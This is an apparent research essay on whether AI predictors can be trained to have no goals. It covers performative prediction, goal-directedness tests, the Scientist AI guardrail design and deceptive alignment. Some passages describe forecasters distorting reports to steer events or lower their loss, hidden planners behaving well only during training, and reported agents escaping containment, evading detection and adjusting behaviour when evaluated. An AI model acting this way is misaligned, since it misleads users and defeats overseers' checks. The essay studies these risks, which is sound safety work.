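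OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, aimed at this problem or put inside a scaffold that searches through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes a language model trained for general reasoning. This rules out an external search program like the one in RAP, but the model could still have searched in its written reasoning. OpenAI published an abridged version of that reasoning, which can't show how many ideas the model tried and dropped. People also did some of the selecting, since OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems and outside mathematicians checked this proof.

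The result also bears on Yudkowsky's 2021 view that a mathematician built from something like GPT-3 would need an outer program, like AlphaZero's, to direct its search. Yudkowsky also observed that an operator could make MuZero search more deeply but had no comparable control over GPT-3. Operators have such control over reasoning models, because they can let the models write for longer before answering. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. A language model can now do much of what Yudkowsky expected the outer program to do.

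The other discovery was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map uses only addition and multiplication to turn three numbers into three others. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, meaning that points close together never land in the same place, then it is reversible everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that is reversible near every point but sends three widely separated points to the same place.

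Mathematicians can check the map with a short calculation, but finding it was much harder. Tao (2026) explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. For the map to be reversible near every point, its Jacobian determinant, a formula built from the map, has to equal a constant other than zero. With polynomials of this size, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Even if a search tried only whole numbers between −12 and 12, the range that contains all the coefficients in Alpöge's map, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ ways to choose the 360 coefficients.

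The right idea makes the search far smaller. Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and a quadratic formed by the other two. This is why three points land in the same place. To get a map in three dimensions, one then restricts the multiplication to a suitable slice. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one of them works.

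Tao worked this out after the discovery, so the map may have been found another way. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Alpöge used Anthropic's language model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map in the announcement. We can't tell from this how the work was divided or how many approaches failed. Tao's count rules out blind trial and error, but not a search through good candidates suggested by mathematical knowledge. Such a search is the most likely explanation, since a map with so many cancellations is hard to guess but easy to check.

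Neither problem required the model to predict how anyone would behave. A candidate solution succeeds if the mathematics is correct, whatever happens in the world. Ngo had expected AI to become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Both discoveries are compatible with that but don't confirm it, because a model could have such goals without using them in a proof. Language models also differ from the narrow system Yudkowsky described as safe, which knows only patterns of proof. They know a great deal about people and can apply their reasoning to many other tasks.

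### Designing something and steering events

Proving a theorem or designing a bridge produces a finished object and requires a search over that object's properties. A bridge designer also has to predict how steel will behave in a storm, but can test candidate designs in a model and hand over the best one, and the storm will not change in response. Running a company means steering events as they happen, among competitors and customers who react to each move. This requires predicting how the world will respond to one's own actions and making new decisions when those predictions fail.

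Soares's best argument, made in a comment on Arnold's post, applies to steering: no oracle could write out a complete plan for a chess game in advance. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan that covers ten replies must handle about 590 trillion sequences. A usable plan must therefore include something that reasons during the game, or the players must keep consulting the oracle. Either way, the system is choosing actions in response to events, and calling it an oracle doesn't make it safe.

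Commenters replied that a person could ask at each point which action would be best, and that answering such questions doesn't give the model a lasting goal. Both points seem right. A person and a model consulted after every development together form a system that steers events, but the model may still have no aim beyond answering the current question well.

Some tasks fall in between. Soares thought it plausible that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could find a cure for cancer without this sort of planning. But much of science involves planning experiments, which Yudkowsky described as searching for setups whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. A design, such as one for a new virus, can also be dangerous even if the system that produced it never tried to influence anyone.

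| Task | Search in its history | Search while solving it | Search over real-world consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with Ruoss and colleagues' network | Yes, by Stockfish | Compares moves, without rollouts | No |
| Unit distance proof | Yes, in training | Very likely, in written reasoning | Not needed |
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes, in training | Likely, but the method is unclear | Not needed |
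| Running a company for years | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, by the system as a whole |

The last row rests on argument and on how people run companies, not on an experiment. It also does not specify whether the search over consequences would happen inside a network, in a scaffold or in the people using them.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a review of Soares's post that even steering isn't automatically dangerous. Byrnes agreed that developers can't get an AI that founds and runs companies without also getting one that tries hard to achieve long-term goals, but listed three ways this might not end badly. The AI might also want to act with integrity and be helpful, strongly enough to override its long-term goal when they conflict. Its motivations might be designed so that betraying people never looks like a good option to it, even in unfamiliar situations. One idea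 is to train the AI on people's judgements of each step instead of on final results, though Byrnes doubted how well that would work. Or people could decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep a person involved in the decisions. Byrnes acknowledged that economic pressure works against this last option, and one commenter on Soares's post expected people to quickly turn any oracle into an agent, because a system that acts is more useful than one that only gives advice.

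## What separates representing consequences from being moved by them?

An AI that only gives advice still has to predict what people will do with it. If a company asks whether to cut its prices, a good answer depends on how customers and competitors would react. The reply that prediction alone gives an AI no goals is right only if the AI can represent these consequences without choosing its answer to bring any of them about. Philosophers make a similar distinction between believing something and wanting it.

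### Beliefs and desires

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in 1957. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may be identical. But if they include butter and the basket contains margarine, the shopper's mistake is in the shopping and the detective's is in the list. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that the shopper deals with the mismatch by changing the basket, and the detective by changing the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire calls for changing the world to fit it.

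In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) used direction of fit to defend the view, which goes back to David Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He argued that having a motivating reason partly involves having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Only desires are such states, so every motivating reason includes a desire. Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by what happens when someone perceives that a thing is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, but a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

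If this is right, a system with only belief-like states resembles the detective. It could forecast the results of every possible action, including the effects of its own answers, without favouring one action over another. The warehouse robot's table of four plans was like this until someone supplied an objective.

Sobel and Copp (2001) object in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that Smith's test doesn't work as a definition. A driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes the road is dry. The belief would disappear only if the driver took the appearance to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition is circular. Some desires also fail the test, such as that of a fair-weather football fan who stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing. These objections matter less for testing a machine, because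 the tester doesn't have to define belief from scratch and can check what makes a particular state change.

Some philosophers think that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any prior desire (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Desire*, 2009). If so, a predictor that learned enough about what is good might be moved by what it had learned. But a network could assign a probability of 0.99 to the statement "it would be good to save this patient" and still have no mechanism connecting that probability to its choice of outputs. Any such mechanism would be an objective in the sense that matters for the main argument.

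### The same forecasts, used differently

The distinction has a simple formal version. Given some evidence x, a predictor outputs the probability of each outcome y:

P(y | x)

An agent outputs the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(y | x, do(a)) × U(y), summed over the possible outcomes.

U(y) is how highly the agent's objective ranks outcome y. The term do(a) means the system itself takes action a, which can differ from seeing that someone else took it, as when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients. A predictor may compute exactly the same probabilities as the agent, including the effects of every action, but its output doesn't depend on U.

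One output usually can't show whether a system has such an objective. A better test is to change what the output would cause, keep the evidence about the question the same, and see whether the output changes. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.4, and the mayor will cancel a parade if the published forecast reaches a threshold. The table compares an honest forecaster with a system that aims to get the parade cancelled but otherwise stays as accurate as it can.

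| Mayor's threshold | Honest forecaster | System that aims to cancel the parade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The threshold doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast that changes with the threshold must be responding to something other than the weather. The two systems give the same answer at a threshold of 0.3, so a tester has to try several thresholds.

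*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do, and what will follow, from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. It calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. If a mayor reads such a predictor's rain forecast before deciding whether to hold a parade, the predictor would take this into account when predicting whether the parade will go ahead, but it would not change the rain forecast.

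### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and ice on the floor makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, so its best choice is to go right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. Kenton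 and colleagues give a procedure that uses many such experiments to work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

Their definition classifies some machines in surprising ways. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A finished policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

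The Sokoban network compares routes before it moves, but if each push suddenly moved a box two squares, the frozen network would presumably go on planning for one, because it responds to the consequences that pushes had during training. With a language model, the test doesn't always require retraining. A user can say in the prompt that the effects of an action have changed, and the model may then act differently without any change to its weights.

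Kenton and colleagues also show how a system that appears only to predict can steer its users. Some researchers had proposed making recommendation systems safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks, so that the system would seem to gain nothing by making those opinions more extreme. But if engineers build the model from past users' clicks, it will reflect how recommendations changed those users. If people responded differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. Under the definition, the system's influence on people's opinions would therefore still be goal-directed.

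Another case is the actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its score depends only on how accurate those estimates are. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Together, the two parts steer towards reward, so a system may have goals even if the predictor inside it has none. But a diagram that treats the actor as a mere mechanism suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The test's result therefore depends on which variables the tester includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

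### The bank run

The rain forecast was an easy case because publishing it can't change the weather. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, the chance of a run is 0.2 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.99 otherwise.

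A common way to score such forecasts is log loss, where lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Both 0.2 and 0.99 are accurate forecasts, because each equals the chance of a run once the newspaper has published it. But a panic is much easier to predict than an ordinary week. A system that chooses its output to minimise its expected loss will publish 0.99 and cause the panic, even though its objective includes nothing about banks.

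Accuracy alone does not determine which of the two forecasts to publish. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss procedures that repeatedly adjust the forecast to fit the outcomes that followed the last one, as if the forecast had not influenced them. If the newspaper starts at 0.4, runs will occur 20 percent of the time and the forecast will settle at 0.2. If it starts at 0.6, there will almost always be a run and the forecast will settle at 0.99. Starting at 0.6 therefore causes a panic, even though nothing in the procedure favours panics.

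The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a human equivalent. A nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief itself makes the player serve that way. The player causes the predicted result without wanting it, so causing a result one predicted is not enough to show that a person or machine had it as a goal.

The test used for the rain forecast is harder to apply to the bank run, because changing how the forecast affects readers also changes the true chance of a run, so even an honest forecaster has to change its answer. A tester can instead reverse the example, so that the chance of a run is 0.01 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. The calm outcome is now more predictable, so a system that minimises its loss would switch to forecasting 0.01. A system that aimed at causing runs would publish 0.8, and one trained by repeated adjustment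 would settle on either forecast, depending on where it started.

Minimising loss can also make a system dishonest. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.15 plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.61. A forecast of 0.1 would be wrong, because the true chance would be 0.2, but its expected loss is only 0.54. Understating the danger makes a run less likely and the outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the error raises it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, that is, every rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that such rules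 can reward experts for manipulating the world.

"Trained to be accurate" can therefore describe both a system that fits its answers to whatever happens and one that chooses its answers partly to make events easier to predict. The two may be indistinguishable as long as their forecasts don't influence events. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a predictor what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the bank example, this would remove the choice between two accurate forecasts, but the answer could be wrong about the actual world once a newspaper had published it.

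### Forecasts about options

A planner uses its model to forecast what would happen under each available action, and these conditional forecasts give the model another opportunity to influence the choice. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example in which a manager wants the option most likely to succeed. Option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time. If the predictor reports both honestly, the manager picks A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If it reports that A would succeed only 20 percent of the time, the manager picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The false forecast isn't penalized because the manager never tries A.

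A predictor would exploit this deliberately if it searched possible reports for the one with the lowest expected loss. Hudson points out that outside selection, such as economic competition, could have the same effect. If companies kept replacing their least accurate forecasters, they would tend to keep those whose errors happened to push managers towards predictable options, even if no forecaster had ever considered the effects of its reports. As with the thermostat and its designers, consequences would then affect the forecasts only through the process that selected the forecasters.

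### Active inference

Some neuroscientists reject the distinction between predictions and desires. According to active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed, the brain can reduce a mismatch between its predictions and its sensations either by revising the prediction or by acting until the sensations match it. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

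One objection to active inference is that a creature which only wanted its predictions to be right should find a dark, silent room and stay there. As in the bank run example, it would prefer whatever is easiest to predict. Defenders reply that people expect food, warmth and company, not a life in dark rooms, and act to make those expectations true.

But this kind of expectation behaves differently from a forecast. If a hungry hiker lost in the mountains can see that there will probably be no dinner tonight, the forecast probability of dinner should fall almost to zero. The "expectation" of dinner persists despite the evidence and leads the hiker to go down the valley to look for a village, so by Smith's test it is a desire.

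The mathematics supports this reply. Models of active inference usually include a separate probability distribution, C, over the observations that the system prefers, and they choose actions partly by how closely the predicted observations match C. Any objective U can be turned into such a distribution by making C(y) proportional to e^U(y). For example, if dinner is worth 3 points more than no dinner, C gives dinner a probability of about 95 percent, however unlikely dinner actually is. The logarithm of C equals U plus a constant, so the preferred predictions express the same goals as U.

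The theory is still a useful warning that a goal can take the form of a prediction. A researcher who looks inside a network only for a separate component that ranks outcomes could miss such a goal. In the Decision Transformer, for example, an operator enters a high return as if it were already known, and the network predicts the actions that would go with it. The return is a target because the operator enters it to get that result, and needs no evidence that it is likely.

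### Degrees, and what to look for

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose measuring how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given objective than by assuming that it acts at random. The assumed degree of competence is whichever fits the behaviour best. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that picks a direction at random scores 0. A system always scores 0 for an objective that its actions can't affect, so forecasting rain doesn't count as trying to change the weather.

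The score depends heavily on which objective the tester chooses. If the objective can refer to the system's own outputs, any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A perfect forecaster would likewise get a high score for pursuing accuracy. To find out whether a forecaster is steering events, the tester has to measure its goal-directedness towards something outside the forecast, such as whether the parade takes place.

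The difference also seems to be one of degree, because a system can have mixed motives. Suppose a rain forecaster minimises its expected log loss but also counts cancelling the parade as worth a 0.1 reduction in that loss. The mayor cancels if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5. If the true chance is 0.1, reporting 0.5 would increase the expected log loss by about 0.37, so the system reports 0.1. If the true chance is 0.4, reporting 0.5 increases the expected log loss by only 0.02, so the system reports 0.5. It misreports only when the true chance is between about 0.28 and 0.5. In a dry climate, where the chance is rarely that high, it would look like an honest forecaster nearly all year.

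Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore a poor way to tell whether a system is moved by consequences or only represents them. Tests are more informative when they focus on cases where a small distortion in the forecast would have a large effect, and vary that effect. If the forecast stays the same when the mayor's threshold moves, or when reaching it leads to a bigger parade instead of a cancelled one, that is good evidence that the mayor's decision isn't influencing the forecast.

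A manager taking advice about several options could sometimes choose one at random and check the forecast for an option that would otherwise have gone untried. But this gives the adviser a reason to be honest about every option only if each has some chance of being chosen, and Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. For example, nobody would give a dangerous drug to a random patient to test whether an adviser had been honest about it.

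Goals about the distant future are not necessarily harder to detect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of a system's influence on a later outcome passes through an earlier state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. If a forecaster were trying to influence next year's election by changing what voters believe this month, a tester could look for its effect on voters' beliefs now.

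These tests can reveal a goal more easily than they can rule one out. The tester may never think of the outcome the system is steering towards, and Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that there is growing evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Looking inside the network could help with both problems. If researchers could find where it represents the mayor's likely reaction, they could edit that representation, as others have done with representations of Othello boards and Sokoban plans, and see whether the rain forecast changed. MacDermott and colleagues expected such methods to work better in unfamiliar situations than measures of behaviour, but in 2024 they considered behavioural measures more practical.

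## Can a powerful predictor be trained to have no goals?

Tests of a trained predictor can fail to detect that it has a goal, so some researchers want a training method that never produces goals. They disagree about whether ordinary training on human text is already such a method.

### Simulators and imitators

"Simulators", an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model trained only to predict text with the laws of physics. The laws of physics govern the movements of both an invading army and the army defending against it, without favouring either side. Similarly, if a text predictor is given a passage about a general, its continuation may contain clever plans, but with another prompt the same network will write the enemy's plans just as readily. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and it attributes goals to the characters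 but not to the network.

The view that a model is a simulator explains well why one model can argue both sides of a dispute. It is less reassuring about safety, because a simulated general with access to real email could do real damage, whether the goal belongs to the general or the model. Unlike the laws of physics, a model is also trained, and training could leave something in the network besides a simulator.

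Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the characters are fairly safe too, at least with regard to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A network that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's. Even if a user asked for a story about an AI conquering the world, the network would write what a human author would write, and the plan in the story wouldn't work because human authors don't know how to conquer the world.

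One gap in the argument is that no human has ever had the chance to take total control, so the training data can't show what people would do with that chance. The argument also covers only extinction, not lesser harms such as fraud, which a perfect imitation of a swindler would still commit. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that training a network to resemble people would produce something much more dangerous than people.

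### The training task and the learned algorithm

Both arguments rest on an inference from what a network was trained to do to what it is like inside. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, warns against confusing the two. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing algebra aren't thinking about either, and monks take vows of celibacy.

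Alexander's example from AI is a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is purely next-word prediction, but Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. It doesn't solve the task by looking up which words usually come before a break.

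Alexander was answering people who dismiss language models as "just" next-word predictors, but his point also applies to goals. A network trained to predict may have no goal of predicting well, just as the monk has no goal of reproducing, and it may have learned some other goal. To show that a predictor has no goals, one has to argue about which algorithms its training is likely to produce.

### Scientist AI

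The most detailed attempt to argue that a powerful predictor can be trained to have no goals is the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor", which describes a design called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 to build a safer kind of AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

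Bengio and colleagues think imitating people is one source of such behaviour, because human text is full of human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, although this does not help with the user's task. Cohen and Hutter rely on good imitation to prevent extinction, whereas Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitation altogether, even though Cohen is an author of both papers. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises the Scientist AI approach as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

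Before training, a program would turn every source into two kinds of records. It would record direct measurements, computation results and proven statements as facts. It would record everything else as something someone said, with the speaker and the date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become the fact that the society said so in 2025. A character's plea not to be switched off would become evidence about the character rather than a pattern for the network to continue.

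Whenever a source makes a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. Suppose a new drug has an even chance of working. The maker's leaflet is certain to say that the drug works if it does, and has a 90 percent chance of saying so if it doesn't. A network predicting the leaflet's text should give the words "this drug works" a probability of 95 percent, but a reader who has seen those words should put the chance that the drug works at only about 53 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.95).

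Bayes' rule gives the second number, and the predictor's training target applies the same rule to every statement:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours simpler explanations, and D_n is the set of n marked records. Updating the prior on these records gives the posterior, P_n. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a network Q approximates it. Training lowers a loss J(Q), which reaches zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question. A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and Q estimates how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the evidence, though it can still be wrong.

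### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training also forbids any update or selection that depends on the effects of using the predictor's answers. Developers could choose between two versions of a predictor by testing both on a fixed set of old records, but not by publishing each version's forecasts for a month and keeping the more accurate one. The second method might favour a version whose forecasts caused a bank run that was easy to predict.

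The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including what would happen if it published a particular forecast. If people later observe those effects, developers can add them to the data for a new training run as ordinary records. But the restriction applies only to training, so customers could still select predictors for their consequences by switching to whichever company's forecasts served them best. Hudson warned about this kind of outside selection.

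Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels should make no difference to the predictor. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast partly determines the direction. To drive the counter to +5 from anywhere, a predictor would have to push it right at both −3 and +3. The symmetry between left and right rules this out because it requires opposite pushes at those two points. It still allows the predictor to drive the counter back to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained network will inevitably make lopsided errors.

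### The bound on dangerous predictors

Perfect training would produce the honest posterior, but real training doesn't reach it. The paper's main theorem is about the imperfect predictors that arise during training.

It assumes that a scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm with and without its release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.001 without the release and 0.003 with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer and a threshold of 1.5 would allow it.

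A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of the harm above a limit chosen by the designers, despite the guardrail. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell describes networks before training, when their weights are random. It is the fraction of dangerous predictors in whichever band has the highest fraction. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. Here are some invented values:

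| R_shell | C_bad | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | one in a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 1 percent |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1, so no guarantee |

The proof is short. If no band starts with more than a fraction R_shell of dangerous predictors, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, then the average fraction after training, taken over all bands, is at most R_shell × C_bad. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think both factors are small.

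The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, sending each of them 100 safety-critical replies, and its guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

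Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example's result depends almost entirely on it. A guardrail that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation would approve most of the 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band had a blind spot that made it dangerous, R_shell would be at least 0.001, as in the last row of the table.

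C_bad is harder to judge. The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something it does reward, such as accuracy. Critics of this argument expect such a link. If planning helps a network predict, and networks that plan are more often dangerous, C_bad could be enormous even though no update depended on a consequence.

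Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that R_shell is small. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers would learn little from sampling them about the low-loss bands where training ends up.

The theorem also leaves out harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. The argument depends on the honest posterior being safe behind the guardrail, which the guardrail's rule doesn't ensure. For example, if 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, all of them might pass, but together they could raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

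### Would the best predictor be a planner?

Predicting something difficult, such as the outcome of a lawsuit, means repeatedly deciding which evidence to examine, which line of thought to follow and when to stop. A network that makes these decisions well is in some sense pursuing accuracy. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that whatever makes such decisions might eventually recognise that it could predict better with more computers, or with control over the events it has to predict. Others add that training on hard problems favours general methods, and that planning is one of the most general methods.

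Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner can pursue only those effects of its actions that it represents. During training, the only effect the network observes from a decision about where to direct attention is on the computation that follows. The simplest model of these effects that fits the network's observations therefore covers only the computation up to its output. The network may know a great deal about the world, but a planner inside it would need an additional rule linking its own choices to the world, and the prediction task doesn't reward learning one.

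This is a good reply for a pure imitator but a weaker one for Scientist AI. Its developers would deliberately train it to predict the effects of publishing its own answers, which would supply part of the missing link. Choosing which evidence to examine is still different from choosing what to publish, but the gap is smaller.

Bengio and colleagues rely more on dividing the work. If a question requires database searches or experiments, the scaffold organises them by rules that people can inspect. If a learned component chooses the searches, training must reward it for making the prediction more accurate, not for changing the world. The system could then search extensively through evidence and explanations without searching for ways to influence events.

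In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, a network that can predict a human planner must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this if it means planning as people do it, but point out that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the network predicts an engineer's emails by working out how to get a batch of computers manufactured. The plan is an intermediate result used to guess the engineer's next word. It has no effect on a factory unless someone connects the network's output to a real email account.

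### Predicting people is harder than being one

Training a network to imitate people doesn't limit it to human abilities, as Yudkowsky (2023) explains in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". To predict the second number from the first, a network has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying, and with large enough primes no known factoring method is practical on an ordinary computer. Predicting a human error is also harder than making one. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a network has to predict what an experiment found, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to do.

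Training therefore keeps rewarding improvements beyond the human level. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if these networks ended up thinking like people. Commenters objected that his argument is about the training task, while his title is about the networks, which is the confusion Alexander later warned about. The objection seems right, because factoring numbers takes skill but no goals, and training can push a network strongly to improve without getting it very far.

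The argument makes Cohen and Hutter's position less reassuring. A perfect imitator's writing would look human, but the network producing it might understand people far better than any person does. As long as the network only imitates, its plans don't use that extra ability. If developers later train it to achieve results, all of that ability is available from the start. Superhuman prediction is not an objection to Scientist AI, which is meant to be better than people at judging what is true.

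### A planner that nobody rewarded

Deceptive alignment is the hardest case for any argument based on training. In this scenario, described by Hubinger and colleagues, a network contains a hidden planner that behaves well only until training ends, so the network's training loss would look perfect.

Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, and they doubt that the scenario carries over to imitation. For it to carry over, the network would need one part that works out what a human would write and another part, the planner, that decides whether to output it. During training, the planner would always decide to output it. Because that decision never varies, the planner wouldn't help prediction, so training should gradually repurpose its weights. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, especially if the two parts share weights.

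An early, clumsy version of such a planner would sometimes mistake training for real use and make a bad prediction on purpose, and training would then weaken it. A network that predicted perfectly in training and crashed afterwards would have the same training loss as the deceptive planner, yet nobody expects training to produce one. But planning, unlike crashing, might help with prediction, so training could produce a planner for that reason, and the planner could pick up a goal by accident.

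Bengio and colleagues answer that the source of the danger makes no difference to their theorem. They argue that a hidden planner would still have to produce a long series of coordinated errors in the guardrail, without memory from one question to the next, and that predictors which do this are rare at every level of loss. But a planner is a common cause that would coordinate the errors, so multiplying their small probabilities as if they were independent is least informative in this case. The risk depends on how many accurate predictors contain such a planner, which the paper does not estimate.

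Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that even an ideal Bayesian predictor might be unsafe. One explanation that fits its data is that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating the data and plan to insert a well-timed false prediction that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation involving these beings is more complicated than one that accounts for the same data directly, so the predictor should give it little weight. Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor can assign probability to a hypothesis about malicious beings without adopting their aims. If the evidence favoured that hypothesis, an honest predictor would report a high risk of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

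### What the design leaves open

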